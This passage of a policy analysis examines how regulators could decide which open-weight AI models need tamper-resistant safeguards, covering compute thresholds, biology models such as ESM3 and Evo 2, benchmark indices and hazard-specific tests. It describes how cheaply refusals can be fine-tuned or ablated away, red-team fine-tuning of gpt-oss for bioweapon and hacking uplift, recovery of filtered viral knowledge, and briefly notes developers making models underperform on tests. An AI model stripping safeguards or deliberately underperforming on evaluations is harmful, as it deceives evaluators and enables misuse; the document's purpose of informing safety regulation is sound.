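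Removing safeguards takes far less compute than these thresholds, and refusal ablation takes no training compute. For Kimi K2, the one-third indicator is about 10^24 FLOP, based on its main training run. Fine-tuning the model on 100 harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each, repeated ten times, would process a million tokens and use about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, five million times less than the indicator. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise its safety training.

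Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications are too small for the rule to cover. The one-third indicator is also a poor guide to capability. DeepSeek's distilled models are modified versions of Qwen2.5, and the fine-tuning that taught them to reason used less than a thousandth of the original compute, so under the indicator Alibaba would still be their provider.

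The blind spot matters less than it seems for a durability requirement, because the developer who publishes the weights is the one who can still do something about tampering. Making an anonymous hobbyist the legal provider of a stripped model would achieve very little. The Commission's reasoning supports this. It says that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third level will change the risk, which implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should allow for them. The wording about systemic risk could also support the argument that stripping a dangerous model's refusals is a significant change, however little compute it takes.

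A developer can foresee that people will fine-tune away a model's refusals, but it can't predict everything else that fine-tuning might bring out. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no technique for bounding how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

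Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest judging a modified model by how much its behaviour differs from the original's. A regulator could compare the two versions' ability across many kinds of task, or compare their answers to the same questions. Indicators that are easier to measure, such as the amount of compute and data used, could replace these tests once experiments had shown that they predict the change. The choice of test would matter a great deal for tampering, because a model that no longer refuses harmful requests may be as good at maths and programming as before. Comparing answers to harmful requests would reveal a large change that a comparison of general ability could miss almost entirely. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how large a change makes a new model.

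### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Other officials soon repeated the accusation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

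Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X with a joke that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the post alongside AI experts who complained that the officials had given no evidence. Some added that a model's outputs aren't under copyright, so distillation wouldn't be theft of intellectual property.

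Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so the gap was about five weeks. That is still too short to plan and pre-train a model of K3's size on Fable's outputs, but long enough for a late round of fine-tuning. With 64 H100 chips, DeepSeek could have distilled its 14B student model in less than a day.

胡 (2026), in *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行*, a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, argues that copying could never have produced a model as good as K3. It credits Moonshot's own design, including a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. According to the commentary, Moonshot's technical report says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. This is good evidence that Moonshot did original work, but not evidence about the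 training data, because a developer can design a new architecture and also train it on a competitor's outputs.

K3 is a strong model with a new design, and the public evidence doesn't establish whether Moonshot trained it on Fable's outputs, or how much difference that made. The answer would hardly affect K3's position under a compute threshold. If Moonshot had collected 100 billion tokens from a teacher with 500 billion active parameters, the Commission's method would add 10^23 FLOP to K3's total, or 1% of the EU threshold, and would not count the compute used to train Fable.

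## Small specialised models

Training compute is an especially poor guide to the capabilities of models built for a single field. The best-documented examples are in biology, where a model that works only with proteins or DNA can beat a much larger general model at its own tasks because it uses no compute to learn English, history or programming.

### Why narrow data goes a long way

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 standard types. They write DNA the same way, using four letters. Developers can therefore train a model on these sequences in much the same way as on text. ESM3, a protein model from the startup EvolutionaryScale, learned by filling in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, structure and function. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, learned by predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence.

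This teaches a model some biology because organisms with a badly broken protein tend to die out, which leaves mostly working sequences in nature. A model that learns which letters are likely at a given position therefore also learns something about which mutations a protein can tolerate.

Tools for a single task can need even less compute. Specialised protein models such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, use about a tenth as much as the top protein language models, according to Epoch AI. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that the specialised tools are often better at their task. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 recent models, concludes that progress in the field depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute.

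Compute still helps when the training data is relevant. ESM3 got better at predicting structures and at the hardest design tasks as its developers scaled it from 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters. But scale barely helped Evo 2 in a test on viruses, many of which its developers had left out of the training data. In *ViroBench* (2026), the 40-billion-parameter version matched about 27.2% of the letters in short viral genes, and the 1-billion-parameter version matched 26.9%. Random guessing among the four letters would match about 25%.

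### Where ESM3 and Evo 2 fall

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) gives the training compute for each size of ESM3. The 6ND formula gives a reasonable estimate for Evo 2, using the 9 trillion DNA letters reported in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). The estimate for the smaller Evo 2 model is an upper limit, because that model may not have been trained on all 9 trillion letters.

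| Model | Weights | Training compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | Open | at most 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.03% |
| ESM3, 7.7 billion | Closed | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.2% |
| ESM3, 98 billion | Closed | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | 11% |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | Open | at most 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 4% |
| Evo 2, 40 billion | Open | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 22% |

None of these models comes near 10^25 FLOP, let alone the 10^26 in American state laws. A lower threshold, 10^23, matters more for biology. It is part of the European Commission's test for whether a model is general-purpose, and it was the American reporting threshold for biology models until January 2025.

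### Whether the EU could designate ESM3

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that it should do this for ESM3. They accept that ESM3 escapes the rules as the Commission now reads them. Their case for a different reading goes as follows:

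1. ESM3 is a general-purpose model under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, because it performs many distinct tasks and other software can build on it.
2. Its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, because it could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier.
3. The Commission can therefore designate it under Article 51(1)(b), whatever its training compute.

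The claim that ESM3 is general-purpose is the weakest part of the argument. Its best support is Recital 98, which says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), should count as showing significant generality. The open ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained this way. It can also predict a protein's structure, infer its function, complete a partial sequence and design a new protein, and the Act doesn't say whether tasks within one science can be distinct enough to make a model general-purpose.

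The Commission's guidelines support a narrower reading. Their indicative test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across an unusually wide range of tasks. The guidelines also give models for chess, weather and physical systems as examples of what isn't general-purpose, and a protein model closely resembles these. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. But treating Recital 98 as sufficient by itself would be too broad, because a weather model with a billion parameters would also qualify. A court could accept the broad reading, but the Commission would have to argue against its own guidelines to defend it.

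The argument also contains a factual mistake. Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest ESM3 used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the Commission's threshold of 10^23, but Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the closed 98-billion-parameter model. The open model used less than 3% of 10^23 FLOP, so it meets neither the compute requirement nor the language requirement. Dropping the language requirement would therefore bring in the closed model but not the open one. The larger Evo 2 would be a better test case, because its weights are public and it fails only the language requirement.

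The claim about high-impact capabilities is also shaky. The Act measures these against the most advanced general-purpose models, and ESM3 is far narrower than any of those, however good it is with proteins. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets Article 51 as also requiring proof that the model poses a systemic risk. But lawmakers evidently had some biology models in mind, since Recital 110 names biological risks and lower barriers to weapons development, and the Act's designation criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input and output.

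Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines to cover models that do many tasks within one field. The Commission could do this alone. Amending the Act to allow designation of models that aren't general-purpose would be a firmer fix, but much slower. They also suggest using export controls and the EU's proposed biotechnology law. All of these measures would come too late to affect the release of the open version of ESM3, whose weights have been public since 2024.

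### The American threshold for biology

Executive Order 14110 avoided the question of generality by setting a separate compute threshold for biological models. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. This figure was provisional, and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace it with its own definition.

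Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which was trained with about six times the threshold compute. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The order probably did not cover xTrimoPGLM-100B, because its developers, Tsinghua University and the company BioMap, are Chinese and had finished training it before President Biden signed the order. The largest version of ESM3, released in 2024, used ten times the threshold compute. The larger version of Evo 2 used more than 20 times the threshold compute, but the Arc Institute released it in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order.

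The word "primarily" left a gap in the biology threshold. Epoch AI pointed to Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, partly on protein and genetic databases. Because most of its data was ordinary text, the threshold probably didn't apply. A developer could include every known protein sequence, then about 7 billion, in a typical 10^25 FLOP training run, and they would still be a minority of the data.

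It is unclear whether any federal rule has replaced the biology threshold. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, an order of 23 January 2025 required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have only a threshold of 10^26 operations, about 45 times the compute used to train the biology model Evo 2.

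### What a lower threshold would cover

A separate compute threshold for biology models is better than a general one, because it can be low without covering thousands of chatbots. At 10^23 FLOP, it would cover the larger Evo 2 model and the largest ESM3. But it would miss the open version of ESM3 and almost certainly EVEscape, a small tool that predicts which mutations help a virus evade immunity.

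Lowering the threshold enough to catch such tools would produce many false alarms. In Epoch AI's survey, compute figures are available for only a minority of models and range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Universities built most of the models, and about half design proteins or small molecules, mainly for medicine. About 23%, or roughly 275 models, have open weights. Few of their developers could pay for proof that their safeguards resist tampering, and most would have no safeguards to test, since only 1.4% of the biology models that aren't frontier language models have any documented safeguards.

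Training data may be a better way to choose which of these models to examine. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A regulator could plausibly examine 38 models, though many of them are probably for developing vaccines or tracking outbreaks. A trigger based on training data would also need to account for data that someone adds later. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but its weights are open, so anyone could train it further on those viruses.

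### Leaving out the hazardous data

Excluding training data weakens a biology model, at least until someone tampers with it. Hayes and colleagues compared the open ESM3, which was trained on filtered data, with a version of the same size trained on unfiltered data. They measured how well each model's predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Excluding the data lowered the correlation from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for other proteins.

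Two teams have since fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had left out. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether the fine-tuned model could pick out immune-escape mutations in a virus absent from its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than chance, the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, and EVEscape scored 0.8. The fine-tuned model also predicted the sequences of viruses it wasn't trained on slightly better than a control version, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

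Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that less than an hour of fine-tuning on one H100 chip restored the model's ability to predict the sequences of viruses closely related to those in the new data. For more distant relatives, much longer fine-tuning helped a little in one case and not at all in another. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had excluded no data. Wei and colleagues also recovered about as much of this ability from the original model's internal states, without fine-tuning.

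Data exclusion therefore has low tamper resistance in this model. It seems to have more in language models, where *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that it withstood more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. But Wei and colleagues call the recovered ability limited and "not readily exploitable", and a better tool for immune escape already existed. Other developers build models specifically for viruses, such as LucaVirus, described in *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*.

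The order of the tests therefore matters. A rule that tested durability first would fail Evo 2, because its safeguard is easily removed. A rule that first measured what the model could do after tampering might clear it, on this evidence. But the evidence is incomplete, because both teams studied the smaller open version and neither tested whether it could design a working virus. Black and colleagues also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have made it look weaker than it is.

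### From a benchmark to a laboratory

Even with a model that scores well on these tests, an attacker trying to build a weapon would still need materials, a laboratory and the skill to use it, and would have to avoid detection. Qureshi and colleagues divide the path from intention to attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They admit that these ratings are subjective and that their seven steps combine the practical obstacles into one. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

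ESM3's best-known success shows how much work remains after the model produces a design. Hayes and colleagues used it to make a new fluorescent protein, a harmless, common laboratory tool. They generated tens of thousands of candidates, chose 88 to test, and found one that glowed dimly. They then had the model refine it and tested 90 more designs before getting a bright one. These were specialists making a single protein, whereas a virus needs several that work together.

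These obstacles would hold back a novice much more than a trained virologist. They may also shrink, because a general-purpose chatbot can explain how to use a specialised tool and interpret its output. Black and colleagues warn that testing each tool separately can miss risks that appear when people combine them. They add that an attacker can tolerate more failed designs than a vaccine developer can, so a model with a poor average score could still be dangerous if it occasionally produced a design that worked. Benchmark scores therefore probably overstate the risk from today's biology models in most people's hands, but a low score is less reassuring when the user is an expert with the resources to keep trying.

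### Chemistry and cybersecurity

Chemistry looks similar to biology, though there is less evidence. Small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's survey, and these tools also learn from specialised databases. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, reported that in under six hours one of their models had proposed 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly toxic. They didn't make any of the molecules, and anyone who tried would have faced the same kind of practical obstacles as in biology. A compute threshold would not have covered the model, because it ran on an ordinary in-house server.

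There is little public evidence of the same pattern in cybersecurity. Qwen models scored higher than Llama models on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, which suggests that training data matters, but larger models scored higher within both families. Hacking also requires broader skills than predicting a mutation's effect. An attacker's model has to read unfamiliar code and documentation, plan a series of steps and recover when one fails, which probably favours large general models. A small model could still be very good at one part of the job, such as spotting a particular type of flaw. Such a model would be easier to misuse than a protein-design model because an exploit needs no laboratory.

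## What an evaluation-based trigger measures

A capability evaluation can flag a dangerous model even if its developer used little compute. Which models it flags depends on what evaluators measure and whether they test the released model or a tampered version. They could use a general index, which combines scores from ordinary benchmarks into one number, or a hazard-specific threshold, such as whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

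### A general capability index

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the JRC, suggests using benchmarks to judge whether a model matches the most advanced ones, as the EU AI Act requires. Its worked example covers 33 models and four tests: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks), GPQA Diamond, and the hardest level of the maths benchmark MATH.

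Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that takes advantage of this overlap. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that differs most from model to model. Statisticians call that sum the first principal component, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The calculation has five steps:

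1. For each benchmark, find the mean score m across all the models and the spread s.
2. Convert each model's score x to (x − m) / s, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale.
3. Run PCA on the converted scores to get a weight p for each benchmark.
4. Multiply each converted score by its weight and add the results.
5. Compare the total with that of a reference model, which the regulator picks to mark the edge of the most advanced group.

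For the four benchmarks in the example, with scores written as fractions of 1, this simplifies to:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The example uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues call that choice arbitrary and say OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. The first component accounts for 69% of the variation between models and the next two for 18% and 6%, so reducing the four scores to a single number loses nearly a third of the variation.

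The index and the EU's compute threshold give different results for all three open-weight models below. The compute figures come from the 6ND formula, using 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Estimated compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Index score | Above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 1.11 | Yes |
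| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 1.83 | Yes |

The index ranks these models in the reverse order of their compute, so it would cover strong sparse models that the compute threshold misses. But its coverage depends heavily on the choice of reference model. If the regulator picked o1-preview, which scores 2.79, the index would cover none of the three models.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in tiers to keep costs down. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, which most developers run anyway, needs no further tests. The next tier has cut-offs of 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH. Only models that pass both tiers take the more expensive tests, in which they fix bugs in real software and enter machine-learning competitions.

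The example also shows how a tiered test can go wrong. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, scored −2.66, below the much older and smaller Llama 2 7B, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Its 50% on MMLU-Pro would have cleared it at the first tier. Hobbhahn and colleagues say this part of their proof of concept was broken. A regulator would probably notice such an odd result for a famous model but might miss it for an obscure one.

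The ranking is otherwise fairly stable. When any one benchmark was dropped, Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, was between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Developers could still train on public test questions or make their models do badly on purpose, although a poor published score would put off customers. Benchmarks also stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests and the cut-off every six months.

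Those updates suit the AI Act but not a durability requirement, because older models would drop below the cut-off without becoming safer. The index also doesn't distinguish a model with virology knowledge from an equally capable one without it, and the tests can't be run on a protein model such as ESM3. Hobbhahn and colleagues designed it to find advanced models, and they leave open whether it is a suitable way to identify systemic risk.

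### Thresholds for a named hazard

AI companies' safety policies mostly use hazard-specific thresholds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments, under which a company must add particular safeguards or restrict access if a model reaches a set level of ability in a hazardous domain. Nearly all published policies have triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

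The wording varies:

- OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is that a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that lets them create known biological threats.
- Anthropic has a higher threshold that concerns help to "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction.
- Meta's 2025 policy starts from outcomes that the company considers intolerable, and its tests look for whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one.
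- Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

These thresholds differ most in whom the model would help. A model could greatly help a novice without teaching a state laboratory anything. "Counterfactual" means that only help beyond what the novice could get elsewhere counts, so the threshold moves as other tools improve. The word "known" excludes new pathogens from OpenAI's definition of High.

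Developers cannot test for any of these thresholds directly, so they use sets of questions as proxies, compare the model's scores with those of human experts, and make a judgement. A statute would also need to say what happens when the evidence is unclear. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its state-programme threshold, and warned that clear answers might soon be impossible. Because nobody can reverse an open release, a model should probably be treated as having crossed the threshold if its developer cannot rule that out, although this would produce more false alarms near the frontier.

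### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public example of a hazard-specific test on an open-weight model is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a compute trigger set at that threshold would not have required any testing of the model.

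Testing only the released version of a model can miss capabilities that tampering exposes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released gpt-oss scored about zero on a set of long questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer. After tampering, it beat the expert score of about 20%.

The team imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions.

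They also tried to make the model more dangerous. For biology, they trained it to browse the web and to answer expert questions, including spotting errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

The comparison models were o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology the team used a version of o3 without refusals. These are the results for the tampered gpt-oss against human experts:

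| Biology test | What it asks | Expert score | Tampered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Plan the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that need hands-on experience | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory protocol | 54% | Below |
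| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% | Below |

Whether the tampered gpt-oss model passes the tacit knowledge test depends on which expert score the evaluators choose. Wallace and colleagues found that it scored one point higher than o3 on that test and lower than o3 on the rest of their own biology tests. The model card, which uses the final release version, puts o3 ahead on tacit knowledge too. In outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the tampered model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. On most of the internal biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to gpt-oss. The team hadn't tampered with those models, so the comparison may exaggerate how much gpt-oss added.

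Tampering made little difference to hacking ability. The specially trained version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional challenges. Without hints, no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, which a few weeks of hacking training apparently doesn't fix. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That is feasible for someone searching public code for flaws but risky for someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

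OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either domain. The test deserves some weight because OpenAI used its own training system, which few attackers could match. But the tools were simple, the training sets were small, and the researchers didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the methods, notes that the study also did not cover better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result for others to build on.

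METR's more basic complaint was that a single benchmark could largely decide whether a model counted as High. By METR's account, o3 had already beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests, and only ProtocolQA kept it below the threshold. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. (METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its review before publication.) A company can use undisclosed thresholds for voluntary decisions, but a legal trigger would need a threshold that outsiders can see.

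The result was also specific to August 2025. OpenAI had already begun treating one closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. The hacking results went out of date faster. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open-weight model with comparable abilities could already be available or could arrive very soon.

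### The release test of Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a similar test in 2026 before publishing its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The modified versions gave no new help, performing about as well as existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, and one of them, FAR.AI, covered the same hazards.

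This test was weaker than OpenAI's, at least as the company describes it. The fine-tuning removed refusals, but in its post the company mentions no extra training to make the models better at biology or hacking, and it gives no scores. It concludes only that Inkling adds little to what people can already download. That finding of low marginal risk can justify a release, but it doesn't establish that the model is below any fixed level of danger.

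### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues adapts a broader one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The earlier document sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning signs in several domains, including cyberattacks and biological threats. Tse and colleagues keep these lines and ask how much sooner a developer should act if it intends to publish the weights. They consider four dimensions:

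- **Deployment environment (E):** where people run the model, for what purpose, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source (T):** who or what could cause harm, from malicious users to faulty integration and unpredictable behaviour after fine-tuning.
- **Enabling capability (C):** what the model can do without additional safeguards. For open weights, this means whatever a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning.
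- **Societal resilience (R):** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because DNA suppliers screen their orders or companies have good cyber defences.

A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Tse and colleagues want evaluators to make one overall judgement rather than run a separate test for each dimension.

The case for lower thresholds on open weights follows from the first two dimensions. Publishing a closed model's weights doesn't increase C, but it makes the environment more permissive and gives every kind of attacker access. Suppose a provider's controls stop nine out of ten attempts at misuse. Without them, the same model would give ten times as much harmful help, even if the number of attackers stayed the same. An ability can therefore be safely below the threshold when a model is hosted but above it when the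 weights are open.

Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be, but they allow that it could rise later if open models help defenders more quickly than they help attackers. Raising it on that basis is reasonable in principle but hard to put into law, because resilience varies between countries and published weights spread across borders. A developer in a country with excellent DNA screening would have to consider attackers in countries with none.

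The framework then sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or maliciously fine-tuned | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take protective measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers an API while it evaluates whether to publish the weights |
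| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspends the release and re-evaluates. If the weights are already public, society-wide defences have to take over |

Developers should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or type of release. Durability, meaning whether safety training survives further training, matters most in the yellow zone. Tse and colleagues say that the remaining risk depends largely on durability once the weights are public, and that estimates of that risk should carry wider uncertainty than for a closed model. They set no minimum level of durability for moving from yellow to green.

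### When the trigger and the durability test merge

The green zone covers modified versions of a model, which raises a logical problem for any law that measures capability after tampering.

If such a law applied a durability requirement to every model that shows a dangerous ability after evaluators tamper with it, no model could be covered by the requirement and also comply with it. For example, a model may contain detailed information about biological weapons, but if its safeguard withstands every attack the evaluators try, they find no dangerous ability and the requirement never applies. If the safeguard breaks, the requirement applies, and the developer has to prove that the safeguard survives tampering when the evaluators have just shown that it doesn't.

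If the trigger tests whether a model is dangerous after tampering, it is the same as the compliance test, and the rule becomes a ban on publishing any model that is dangerous after tampering. Lawmakers might be happy with that, and it would be simpler to explain. But a developer with a strong safeguard would have no duty to document it or retest it when someone invents a better attack.

Using different budgets for the two tests separates them only partly. Let *b* be the cost of breaking a safeguard, *t* the budget of the evaluators who run the trigger, and *r* the budget that the safeguard must withstand. For a model with a dangerous ability underneath:

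- the trigger covers the model if *b* ≤ *t*;
- the model complies if *b* > *r*;
- it is covered and complies only if *r* < *b* ≤ *t*.

If the budgets are equal, no model satisfies the last condition. If *t* is smaller than *r*, the trigger clears some models that would have failed the durability test. If *t* is $1 million and *r* is $100,000, a model whose safeguard costs $300,000 to break is covered and passes the durability test, even though the evaluators have shown that anyone with $300,000 can get the dangerous ability. In practice, attacks differ in kind as well as cost, and *TamperBench*, by Pandey, Vajpayee and colleagues, points out that researchers have no standard way to evaluate tamper resistance.

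A cleaner solution is to run the trigger evaluation on a version of the model without safeguards. Developers can often supply one, as OpenAI did with o3. If a developer adds refusal training to a finished model or removes knowledge from it, it can keep a copy from before that step. Evaluators measure what this copy can do with good tools and extra training. If it is dangerous, they attack the version intended for release to see how well its safeguards hold. A capable model with a durable safeguard is then subject to the durability requirement and meets it, which is the outcome the requirement is meant to encourage.

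When the safeguard is ordinary refusal training, it currently makes little difference whether an evaluation tests a tampered model or a version without safeguards. OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, so the tampered model effectively had no safeguards. The choice will matter more if safeguards become harder to remove.

### Models that never learned the hazard

A developer that filters virology papers out of the training data has no earlier copy of the model that contains that knowledge. The developer could remove the model's refusals and test its remaining capabilities. A well-filtered model would score low, and the requirement wouldn't apply. But the test wouldn't show whether an attacker could easily add the missing knowledge, as researchers partly did with Evo 2 in under an hour.

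The developer could instead train a second version of the model on unfiltered data and test that. EvolutionaryScale did this with the smallest ESM3, but for a frontier model it would roughly double the cost of training. It would also create the dangerous model the developer was trying to avoid, and what that model could do would trigger the requirement to prove that the harmless, filtered version resists tampering.

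Comparing a model with a similar existing one is cheaper but less exact. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology datasets. It did not make the same reduction for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues gave both models the same anti-refusal training and found that they did about equally well in biology. The reduction had no obvious effect, so a developer shouldn't get an exemption just for saying that it filtered its data.

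For filtered models, measuring after tampering works better. Evaluators would fine-tune the model on the missing material, up to a stated budget, and then test what it can do. In Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the strongest test of data filtering is similarly its effect on dangerous capability, which researchers can measure by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, so evaluators would also need to let the model read hazardous documents while it works.

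| Model | Trigger tests the tampered model | Trigger tests a version without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with refusals that break easily | Covered, can't comply | Covered, fails the durability test |
| Dangerous, with a durable safeguard | Not covered | Covered, passes |
| Filtered, but the knowledge is easy to restore | Covered, can't comply | Not covered (a miss) |
| Filtered, and the knowledge is hard to restore | Not covered | Not covered |

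Merging the two tests does less harm when the developer relied on data filtering, because the safeguard is the model's lack of dangerous knowledge. If evaluators can't restore a dangerous ability within a realistic budget, there is no hidden ability for a further safeguard to block. A rule could therefore have evaluators test the version without safeguards where one exists, and also fine-tune the model on the missing material where the developer filtered the data. This would also give developers a reason to filter their data well.

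## Running an evaluation-based trigger in practice

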